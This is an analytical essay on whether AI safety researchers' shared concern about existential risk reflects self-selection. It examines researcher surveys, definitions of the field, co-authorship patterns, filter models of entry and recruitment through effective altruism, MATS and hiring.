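Several AI researchers distrust the AI Impacts figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. For some of them, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich thought almost any answer could then support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because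 the questions about extinction didn't say how it would happen. Critics also noted that Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism had supported AI Impacts. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people thought.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint about wording. The 2023 survey split four versions of the questions about extinction or similar outcomes among respondents. Three versions produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%, so a single odd phrase can't explain the result. This doesn't fully answer Dietterich, who objected to the assumptions and emphasis of the survey as a whole. The low response rate is another concern. Roughly 14% of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part, and those most interested in the subject may have been the most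 eager to respond.

A University College London survey asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had them answer in their own words instead of giving probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse through error or poor judgement (10%), misinformation (9%) or job losses (7%). A further 4% named alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of getting AI to follow human values and instructions. Many safety researchers would regard this as the same worry as existential risk, but the combined share is still only about 7%.

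O'Donovan and colleagues' result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, although they see it as a correction. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Researchers answer an open question with what is already on their minds, whereas a question about probability asks them about a risk they might not have raised themselves. Ordinary AI researchers don't resemble the 59 people at the summit in their answers to either kind of question. Safety researchers are therefore set apart by their agreement that the risk is both substantial and worth a career, a belief that could plausibly decide who enters the field.

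### What should come first

Safety researchers disagree more openly about what to do. Of FAR.AI's 17 interviewees, seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight didn't necessarily disagree with either group, because not every subject came up in every interview. Some interviewees worried more about inequality, the collapse of institutions or people gradually losing influence. Asked about the movement's mistakes, some said it had helped the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race. Others mentioned its insularity, or its calls for a pause in AI development, which they considered unhelpful.

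The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. The division is probably even wider, because nobody at MIRI was available for an interview. MIRI has been one of the field's most influential organisations, and many of the interviewees criticised it.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on course to succeed. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evals (tests of what models can do and how they behave), and least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

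Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what the rest of the community thought. Respondents were good at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues found promising, but they misjudged several other views. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, a view most respondents rejected.

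Researchers who misjudge what their colleagues believe could make the field look more uniform than it is, even without self-selection or fear of losing a grant. A researcher who thinks that everyone else expects AGI by 2029 may keep quiet about her doubts, even if most of her colleagues share them and no funder would mind.

The clearest disagreement with the funder comes from the 2026 summit. Respondents rated how much more or less effort the existential-risk community should put into various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on preventing people from using AI to seize power had the strongest support, with an average of +0.78. Work on preventing takeover by a misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less effort. When respondents chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked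 tenth of fourteen. Attendees also broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people, not money.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals is motivated mainly by fear of misaligned AI. Many leaders of the field would apparently spend any additional money on something else, so they are not simply repeating the funder's views on priorities. They may still approve of the earlier spending and just not want the programme to grow.

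The summit attendees' agreement about human power grabs may partly reflect the organisers' influence. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had recommended essays promoting concern about such power grabs. An organiser replied that attendees had themselves voted for many of these essays, and that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them.

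### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

The same critic guessed that the people at the summit represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others listed groups with different outlooks, including MIRI and its allies, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. A survey that reached more of these groups might have found less agreement.

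The boundary of the whole field raises the same problem. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a simple definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this if asked. In practice, people in the field often reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Research on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, misinformation or the theft of artists' work then counts as marginal or as something else, usually AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition because it would make people judge efforts to reduce harm on their merits.

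The choice of definition can create or remove agreement even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 200 researchers study harms from AI. Half study the loss of control over powerful systems, and 90 of them think existential risk is a serious danger. The other half study bias and privacy, and 20 of them think so. Under the narrow definition, which includes only the first group, 90% of the field agrees. Under the broad definition, which includes both groups, 55% agrees.

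If a safety researcher is defined as someone who worries about existential risk, then safety researchers agree by definition that the risk deserves work, and neither self-selection nor funder pressure is needed to explain the agreement. The agreement is an empirical finding only if the definition depends on something else, such as the subject a person studies. Someone could work on interpretability because it is interesting or well paid and think the danger is negligible. The surveys don't show how many such people there are, because their recruitment methods were likely to miss them. Berg and colleagues, for instance, found nearly all of their respondents by posting on the rationalist forum LessWrong.

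Studies of published research also have to decide which papers count as AI safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they took everything from the two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added to an earlier collection of 383 papers by searching the output of 35 named organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include MIRI, Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They left out blog posts, where much of the newest safety research first appears.

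Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, while the safety papers dealt more with anticipating what AI systems might become able to do. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. The method was reasonable, but they acknowledge that it may have biased the selection. A list of organisations already known for safety work will tend to confirm the existing idea of what safety work is. For example, a researcher who studies dangerous failures in hospital software at an unlisted university would probably not appear in either collection.

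### Separate circles of co-authors

Safety and ethics researchers also seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 with ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled papers and authors according to which set of terms their work contained. Of the co-authorship ties, 83.1% joined two people with the same label.

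The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a tie between the two groups counts once in the overall total but appears in the figures for both groups. The three percentages are consistent with a split in which, of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. In that case, 47 of the 64 ties involving safety researchers are internal, or about 73%. If the same people had chosen co-authors at random, about 51 of every 100 ties would have been within one group.

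The true separation is probably smaller than the difference between 83% and 51% suggests. Authors get their labels from the papers they write, so writing a safety paper together makes both co-authors more likely to count as safety researchers. The method therefore builds in some agreement between co-authors' labels. Roytburg and Miller also left out authors with only one paper in the collection, and 51% of those who remained had used terms from both lists. However, the few links between the two sides are fragile, because 5% of papers account for more than 85% of them.

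Co-authorship patterns can show that two groups are separate, but not why. People usually write with colleagues who study the same subject, so heart surgeons and dermatologists would probably show a similar pattern even if they had no quarrel. A safety researcher may never write with an ethicist because she thinks work on bias is a distraction, because no ethicist works in her building, or because the fellowship that trained her introduced her only to other safety researchers.

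## How entry filters produce agreement

Leaders of the safety field gave a median p(doom) of 25% in 2026, compared with 5% or 10% among machine-learning authors in 2023. A gap of that size can arise without anyone changing their mind. If people join a field only when they are already worried, its members will be much more worried than the population they came from, and they may also be more alike.

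### A threshold for entry

Suppose the people who might go into AI safety have a median p(doom) of 5%, and only those above 10% enter the field. Suppose also that they all keep their original opinions and none of them fears funders. The entrants' beliefs then depend on how widely opinions vary in the original pool.

This calculation is easier in log-odds than in percentages, because percentages can't go below zero and most of the pool is crowded near the bottom of the range. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the natural logarithm of 1/19 is −2.94. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or −2.20 in log-odds. Each doubling of the odds is a step of the same size on the log-odds scale, so a normal distribution (a bell curve) is a reasonable first guess at the shape of opinion. If the curve is centered at −2.94 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.8, about two-thirds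 of the pool lie between 0.9% and 24%.

The threshold cuts off the left-hand part of the curve and leaves a truncated normal distribution. Its average is

E[X | X > a] = μ + σλ, where λ = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)) and α = (a − μ) / σ

- X is a person's p(doom) in log-odds, and E[X | X > a] is its average among people above the threshold.
- μ is the middle of the original curve, −2.94, and σ is its standard deviation, 1.8.
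- a is the threshold, −2.20.
- α is the distance from the middle of the curve to the threshold, counted in standard deviations. Here it is 0.415.
- φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, 0.366.
- Φ(α) is the share of the pool below the threshold, 66.1%, so 1 − Φ(α) is the share who qualify, 33.9%.
- λ is how far the average entrant lies above the average of the whole pool, again in standard deviations. Here it is 0.366/0.339, or 1.08.

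The average entrant is therefore at −2.94 + 1.8 × 1.08, or about −1.00, which converts back to 27%. The median entrant is at about 23%. The standard deviation among entrants is σ√(1 + αλ − λ²), or 0.96, so the filter removes nearly half of the original spread.

| Threshold | Share of pool who qualify | Median entrant | Average entrant (from log-odds) | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
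| None | 100% | 5% | 5% | 1.80 |
| 2% | 70% | 10% | 11% | 1.26 |
| 5% | 50% | 15% | 18% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 34% | 23% | 27% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 19% | 35% | 40% | 0.84 |

Even a threshold of 2%, which excludes fewer than a third of the pool, roughly doubles the median.

The entrants are more alike than the original pool in log-odds, but less alike in percentage points. The middle half of the pool's estimates lies between 1.5% and 15%, and the middle half of the entrants' between 15% and 38%, which is a wider range. But the odds at the top of the range were 11 times those at the bottom before the filter, and are less than 4 times after it. Agreement rises even more on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk is above 10%. Only 34% of the pool think it is, but all of the entrants do.

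### How well the threshold fits the surveys

With a threshold of 10%, the model's median is close to the 2026 summit's median of 25%. Its 25th percentile is also close (15%, against 14% at the summit), but its 75th percentile is too low (38%, against 50%). The model predicts that about three of the 59 leaders would be at 70% or more, but nine were.

A sharp cut-off is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 survey, in which eight of 19 safety researchers put the chance of a drastically worse future at 10% or less. Those low answers are even more surprising because the question covered more outcomes than p(doom) does.

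A gentler filter is more realistic. Suppose a person's chance of entering is proportional to the square root of their odds, so that someone at 17% is twice as likely to enter as someone at 5%, and someone at 50% is a little over four times as likely. If X is the log-odds, this filter multiplies the bell curve by e^(X/2), which shifts the whole curve up by half its variance and leaves the standard deviation at 1.8. Half of 1.8² is 1.62, so the median rises to −1.32, or 21%, and the middle half of the entrants runs from 7% to 47%.

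A mild preference can raise a field's median about fourfold without making its members agree more than the pool they came from. Uniformity requires a filter closer to a threshold. The summit's middle half, 14% to 50%, falls between the results of the two versions, so a filter that admits a few doubters would probably fit best.

None of this proves that a filter is at work. The threshold and the standard deviation are both assumptions, and two adjustable numbers can easily be made to match one median. A standard deviation of 1.8 is at least plausible, since it puts 34% of the pool above 10%, and AI Impacts found that between a third and a half of machine-learning authors gave a probability of at least 10%. But with the same 10% threshold, a standard deviation of 1 gives a median entrant at 15%, and one of 2.5 gives 32%. Treating machine-learning authors as the pool is also a guess, because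 many recruits are students who have never published a machine-learning paper. Persuasion could also produce the same median without a filter, since training that multiplied everyone's odds by a little over six would raise a group's median from 5% to 25%.

### Losing the audience round by round

The threshold model treats entry as a single decision. In practice, people usually hear the case for AI risk in stages, perhaps an article, then a book, then a long conversation with someone who works on it. They can lose interest at any point. The LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how this gradual dropout can mislead believers.

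Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments for it. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on the arguments' true strength plus a random error, which is equally likely to make them seem stronger or weaker than they are. People who are unconvinced at this point stop looking into the claim. The others explain their remaining doubts, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to continue.

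Suppose there are four rounds, each convinces 70% of the people who hear it, and a person's reaction to one round is independent of their reaction to the next. The numbers for a starting group of 1,000 people are as follows.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Drop out | Share of hearers who end up believing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 24% |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 | 34% |
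| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 | 49% |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 | 70% |

Of the people who heard all four rounds, 70% believe the claim, compared with 24% of the 1,000 who began. A believer can truthfully report that most people who have studied the full case accept it, and that agreement rises the further people go. This is because only people who accepted the earlier rounds went on to the later ones. If all 1,000 had heard all four rounds, and each still needed to accept every round to believe the claim, there would again be 240 believers and 760 sceptics.

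A filter like Trammell's would also produce the correlation Field found between knowing the safety literature and taking catastrophic risks seriously, even if reading it changed nobody's mind.

Making each argument more convincing doesn't solve the problem if the number of arguments also grows. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of ten arguments, each argument convinces 90% of its listeners, and only those it convinces hear the next one. Then 387 people hear the last argument and 349 accept it. The claim has the support of 90% of those who heard the whole case, although nearly two-thirds of the original audience rejected one of the arguments.

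### Why each sceptic looks wrong

Trammell thinks the effect is worse when the case is a long chain of individually plausible steps. The 760 sceptics in the example then have four different objections. Three hundred reject the first step, but the other 700 of the 1,000 people who considered it accepted it, including every sceptic who dropped out later. The 210 who reject the second step are also a minority of those who considered it. For each objection, most people who know the reply find it good, including all of the believer's colleagues. A believer can therefore win each of these arguments while holding a view that three-quarters of the original audience rejected.

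Raemon, a LessWrong user, commented on the post that his own experience was different. He had held back from accepting the arguments for AI risk because he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. Over four years he read replies from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and thought many of the critics barely understood the main points. Their poor engagement moved him, which is a stronger reason than a failure to engage at all would have been. He has since seen some critics deal with most of the real issues, though none has convinced him that the risk is small.

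Bad replies from critics are some evidence for a claim, as Noosphere89 grants in his answer. But Raemon is judging the replies as someone who went on to accept the case, and Trammell's process would leave such a person unimpressed by most objections whether or not the claim was true. A panel of neutral judges might not help either unless they judged the whole chain, because in the example 70% of them would side with the believers on any single step.

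1a3orn, another writer whom Noosphere89 quotes, points out that a weak early argument can protect the later ones from informed criticism. Suppose the first round convinces only 20% of the audience and the others still convince 70%. Just 69 people now end up as believers, but they are still 70% of those who heard every argument. The number who drop out at round two, three or four falls from 460 to 131, so far fewer critics know the later arguments. 1a3orn compares this to fraudulent e-mails whose absurd stories put off everyone except the people most likely to send money. Rude leaders can have a similar effect, because fewer outsiders bother to read them closely enough to refute them. In 1a3orn's view, nobody has to intend this, since movements that happen to discourage informed critics tend to last longer.

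### Why sceptics seldom write detailed rebuttals

If the case for AI risk is flawed, a believer might reasonably ask why so few critics have explained the flaw at length. The people best placed to do so know all the arguments, and most of them are believers. Someone who stopped after the first of four rounds of arguments would have to study the other three, which could take months, to refute a danger she thinks is imaginary. Most astronomers have never published a careful refutation of astrology for the same reason. By contrast, a person who takes AI risk seriously can make a career of writing about it. The filter on who enters the field therefore also affects which arguments get made, because the people who spend years looking for new ones mostly start out convinced.

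Ben Garfinkel had unusually good reasons to write as a critic, because AI risk was part of his job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he still considered it a high priority. In a 158-minute interview, published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he went through the standard case and explained why he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, which introduces 80 minutes of video from an AI safety reading group, also came from inside the field.

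Garfinkel then answered readers' written questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and one of his recollections fits Trammell's argument well. He says that a few years earlier, the part of the EA community most concerned with the long-term future had felt that every existing criticism of the classic arguments was weak. Over the next two or three years, many of its members, including Garfinkel, grew more sceptical of those arguments. One influence was a 2018 post by the safety researcher Paul Christiano against a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly leaps far ahead of human abilities. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

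Some people had raised similar objections. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, protested that he and others there had noticed many of the problems. Garfinkel agreed, and named Hanson and Katja Grace of AI Impacts as people who had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. So a shortage of written criticism can't be the whole explanation. Garfinkel thought the community had also tested the arguments too little and deferred too much to prominent members.

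He was relying on memory and warned that he might be exaggerating. Another researcher in the same discussion, who remembered 2016 and 2017 differently, thought that few people had changed their minds in a major way and that the average had moved mainly because a younger generation had arrived with different opinions. That would also be selection, but in the opposite direction from the threshold model, because the newcomers were less alarmed than the people already there.

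Detailed criticism from outside the field remained scarce. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues (2025) wrote that scepticism about existential risk from AI had received little rigorous treatment despite extensive media coverage. They cited public critics such as the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, who argue, among other things, that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems. A critic can make that objection without working through the whole argument about extinction, and may be right about the distraction however large the risk is.

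### Limits of the two models

Neither filter depends on whether the claim is true. The table of four rounds could equally describe 1,000 students working through a correct but difficult proof. Some can't follow a step and leave, and those who reach the end are right. Noosphere89 thinks the two situations are especially hard to tell apart in fields where a few people are far more able than everyone else, because a small group might have seen something that others can't follow. He also quotes a view that this kind of ability matters less in machine learning, which relies heavily on experiments and engineering, than in pure mathematics or theoretical physics.

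Trammell's effect also weakens when reactions to the rounds are correlated. A person who finds the first argument natural will probably like the second, and one who barely accepted the first will probably object soon. Suppose half the audience has a 90% chance of accepting each round and the other half has a 50% chance, so the first round still convinces 70% overall. Then 427 of the 1,000 people hear the last round and 359 accept it, which is 84% of those who heard it and 36% of those who began. If reactions are perfectly correlated, anyone who accepts the first round accepts them all, and 700 people become believers.

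Correlation makes the remaining group more uniform but its agreement less misleading. With independent rounds, the share of believers among those who heard everything is 2.9 times their share among those who began. The ratio is 2.3 in the mixed audience and 1.4 in the extreme case. The sceptics also become harder to dismiss one by one, because more of them leave at the same step with the same objection. Whether people hear the arguments strictly in order matters less. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Noosphere89's post, suggests that they may sample all the arguments at once and give up when their general patience runs out, and he doubts that this would change the result much.

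Another weakness of the threshold model is that p(doom) alone doesn't decide who enters. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was low for the field but not uniquely low, and more than high enough to justify a lot of work. A person who reasons that way can enter the field with an estimate that a 10% threshold would exclude. Someone who cares less about distant generations, or doubts that research can do much about the danger, might need a p(doom) of 30% before giving up another career.

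## Recruitment through effective altruism and the rationalist community

Whether AI safety has a filter like the ones modelled above depends on how people enter the field. A common route has six steps: a book or online forum, a university group, an introductory course, career advice, a research fellowship and a first job. Self-selection can have the most effect in the early steps, which newcomers largely choose for themselves, whereas gatekeepers select who gets the fellowship and the job.

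### An imaginary student

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer-science student at an American university who cares about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She looks for like-minded people and joins a student organisation, where she reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. Discussions there about how to do the most good lead her to choose a career in reducing AI risks. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads the safety papers that people post on the same forums.

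The second premise of the self-selection argument is that most people are convinced before they enter. Whether this student fits it depends on what counts as entry. She is convinced by the time she takes the job, but she may have had no opinion about extinction when she joined the student group.

Ahmed and colleagues call people working on AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Their qualitative study describes how members build and maintain this community at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that recruitment and research sustain each other. For instance, a prize for essays on AI risk could produce new arguments and also introduce the winner to potential employers.

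Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, how the study began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events, and in 2022 it suddenly gained a rich new patron, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. She wanted to know how outsiders encountered the group. Some were computer science professors who took his foundation's money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Others wore clothes with effective altruist logos and told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Neither the professors nor the people wearing the logos fit the second premise well.

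The study shows that a cohesive community exists and has ways of passing on its ideas. It doesn't measure what anyone believed before joining, and it deliberately excludes other groups concerned with AI's harms, so it can't show how much of the safety field belongs to the community. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, whose editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had faulted some of the papers as too negative or too sweeping about the people they described. For the special issue, the contributors reviewed one another's work. This may have protected good research from defensive reviewers, but it also meant that researchers criticizing a like-minded community had their work reviewed by people who shared their views.

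### Forums and student groups

People choose for themselves whether to read a book or a public forum. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his very long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with their decision to join the field. People who dislike his style or his conclusions can stop at any point, and most who finish will have enjoyed at least one of the two. Readers don't need to believe in existential risk at this stage, but that belief gives them a reason to keep reading.

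To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of excellent alignment work to LessWrong. According to the Forum's moderators, a job in alignment is not enough. The rule doesn't explicitly require any particular belief, but newcomers have to impress existing members in the place where those members like to argue.

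University groups recruit more actively. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post on field-building, describes effective altruism's classic "pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer reasons that bringing in "two other people like me" would multiply her impact. (The post also points out that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do any research.) Even if she only means people as useful as herself, she will find them most easily among her friends, who probably share more of her opinions than random students do.

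Some students find this kind of recruitment repellent. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argues that student groups in effective altruism were driving away great people, often those the movement needed most. He says organisers tried to engage as many newcomers as possible because that is easy to count, and that this led to worse reasoning and other losses that are harder to measure. He compares this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

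If Hawking is right, the groups filter students by temperament as well as belief, because those who want to scrutinize arguments soon leave. The field then loses possible critics who might have come to agree about AI risk but would have tested the case for it harder. However, Hawking gives an insider's judgement and no count of the students who left. Such a count would be hard to make because people who stop attending a student society rarely explain why.

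Those who stay may also accept the conclusions without good reason. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of a reading group may skim the texts and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway. These students would still count as believers when they apply for a fellowship.

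*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* goes further, arguing that agreement within effective altruism increasingly comes from selection effects, incentives and community-building methods, and less from open inquiry. It criticises the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports many of these groups. The critic concedes that any community organised around shared principles will converge to some extent. The evidence includes a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of voters called effective altruism an ideology, but people who vote in such polls are themselves self-selected.

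### Courses and career advice

The next steps are more like education. BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses on AI safety, ARENA trains people in the technical skills, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation with roots in effective altruism, advises people on careers. A careers adviser can affect which jobs people hear about and whether they think they are suited to one, but can't keep anyone out of the field.

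In 2022 the founder of a careers service for AI safety told someone he met at an effective altruism conference in Boston that most of his clients were young effective altruists who wanted to know how to get a job in the field. He said they didn't feel able to work out which parts of the field needed help, and he was surprised that so many people were so keen on work they found so confusing. This is a second-hand account of one man's clients, but if it is typical, people choose the field before they understand it well, partly because they trust those who recommend it.

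Figures on course participants' later careers are hard to interpret because some participants might have entered the field anyway. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of statistics, cites a finding that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 participants were working full-time in AI safety. Suppose 37 of 100 participants later had safety jobs. If 30 of those 37 had already been applying for such jobs before the course, it might account for at most seven new researchers, but if none had, it might account for all 37. The compilation may also be unreliable, because it puts all philanthropic funding for the field in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, whereas Coefficient Giving alone reports $168 million.

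### How MATS chooses its fellows

The best evidence on gatekeepers comes from MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. It pairs newcomers with mentors from organisations that, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, include Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some fellows get an extension of six months or more. In an unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) examined what predicted success in applying to its summer 2026 programme and several earlier ones.

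Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose their preferred research areas. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable applicants and then scored the rest. Those with high scores could apply to particular research groups, called streams, which ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
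|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Had a work test or similar attention from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

For people who wanted to do experimental research, by far the largest group, the score was

Score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

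Technical execution is weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The relevance multiplier is 1.0 if an applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent field and 0.60 if it is distant.

This formula doesn't measure p(doom), but its multiplier strongly favours people who have already done similar work. In a hypothetical example where MATS scores each skill out of ten, two applicants each get 7 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. One has published on deception in language models and gets 6 for research skills, which the multiplier leaves unchanged. The other is an outstanding physicist who gets 10, which the multiplier for distant experience reduces to 6. Both end with 6.5. A programme has good reason to prefer someone who knows the subject, but people who already know it are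 more likely to have come through the forums, courses and student groups.

MATS also gave applicants a "ToC alignment score", which comes closer to a test of outlook, and describes it as a cheap and effective screen. ToC usually means "theory of change", an account of how work would lead to a good result. The analysis doesn't define the score, so it could reward people who share the programme's goals, or people who can explain clearly how their research would make AI safer, which a sceptic could learn to do without believing in the danger.

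The other is a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation, which was the strongest signal of any type of reference. It predicted selection better than it predicted mentors' later opinions of the fellows. Other information about the applicant accounted for most of its value in predicting those opinions. MATS still recommends pointing out such references to the streams in future. Applicants can only get them by working with people in the field, which is much easier for someone who has lived in Berkeley than for a capable statistician in Nairobi.

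MATS has trouble identifying the best researchers from their applications, so a familiar name or a shared vocabulary can decide between strong candidates who are hard to separate on merit. In three rounds, a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors rated them afterwards. Everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. These correlations somewhat understate how useful the information was, because mentors only rated applicants who got in.

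The programme's public invitations are much more open than this suggests. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS wrote that it "explicitly looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook". A later call, with a September deadline, welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show "strong reasoning and research potential", and MATS also encouraged people from national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear policy to apply. Neither criterion mentions belief in existential risk. But MATS told applicants for the summer programme that its focus was "reducing risks from unaligned AI", which it considers one of the world's most urgent problems. People who think the problem is imaginary have little reason to apply, so much of the selection by belief probably happens before MATS receives any applications.

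Most fellows whose careers are known stay in the field. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only one person was working on making AI more capable. The share of all surveyed alumni doing safety research would be about 36% if no non-respondents were doing it and 90% if all of them were. In an advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS claimed that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security.

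### Getting the first job

Employers are even choosier. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that "hyper-selective hiring" was keeping promising candidates out of the field and that automation was making this worse by raising the standard human employees have to meet.

A small organisation with hundreds of applications has little time to get to know strangers. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that he would have to vet "a random person from the internet", whereas "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier."

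Altair was describing convenience, and the people he knows may disagree with him about many things. But a researcher who has spent years in the safety community will mostly know others who chose to spend time there. Preferring to hire acquaintances therefore brings the community's existing opinions into its new organisations, even if nobody asks candidates about p(doom). Fellowships help outsiders get to know people in the community. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

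In interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations, five of the seven independently described screening questions about candidates' values. In practice, these questions tested whether candidates had attended certain events, taken part in certain programmes and learned the right vocabulary. Someone can therefore pass by spending time in the community, and being very worried about AI is not enough to pass. One applicant described the same experience differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about alignment with its values or about competence.

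At most steps of the route, then, belief helps but isn't required. Small advantages can still add up. Suppose 1,000 students who are worried about AI and 1,000 who aren't all read the same book. At each of the five later steps, half of the worried students continue and a third of the others do. That ratio is only 1.5 to 1, and the people involved might not notice it. After five steps, 31 of the worried students have jobs, compared with four of the others, and the worried students make up 88% of the new researchers. The result is the same whether students drop out by choice or someone turns them down, so the 88% alone wouldn't show whether self-selection or gatekeeper selection produced it.

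### People the route excludes

The 18 professionals averaged about 15 years' experience in technology, government, law and other fields. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven said they had reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Another complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". A public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to do well in AI safety, although her own work had mostly involved making decisions with too little information.

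None of this shows that employers were rejecting sceptics. The professionals named fear of existential and catastrophic risk among their reasons for wanting to join, so at least some of those who failed to get in agreed with the field's central claim. They lacked contacts, the right vocabulary, or the money for a long search. Excluding worried outsiders as well as sceptical ones makes a field socially narrow but does less to make it agree about p(doom). The sample is also skewed, because most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about problems with hiring in AI safety, and people who had found a job quickly would have had less reason to respond.

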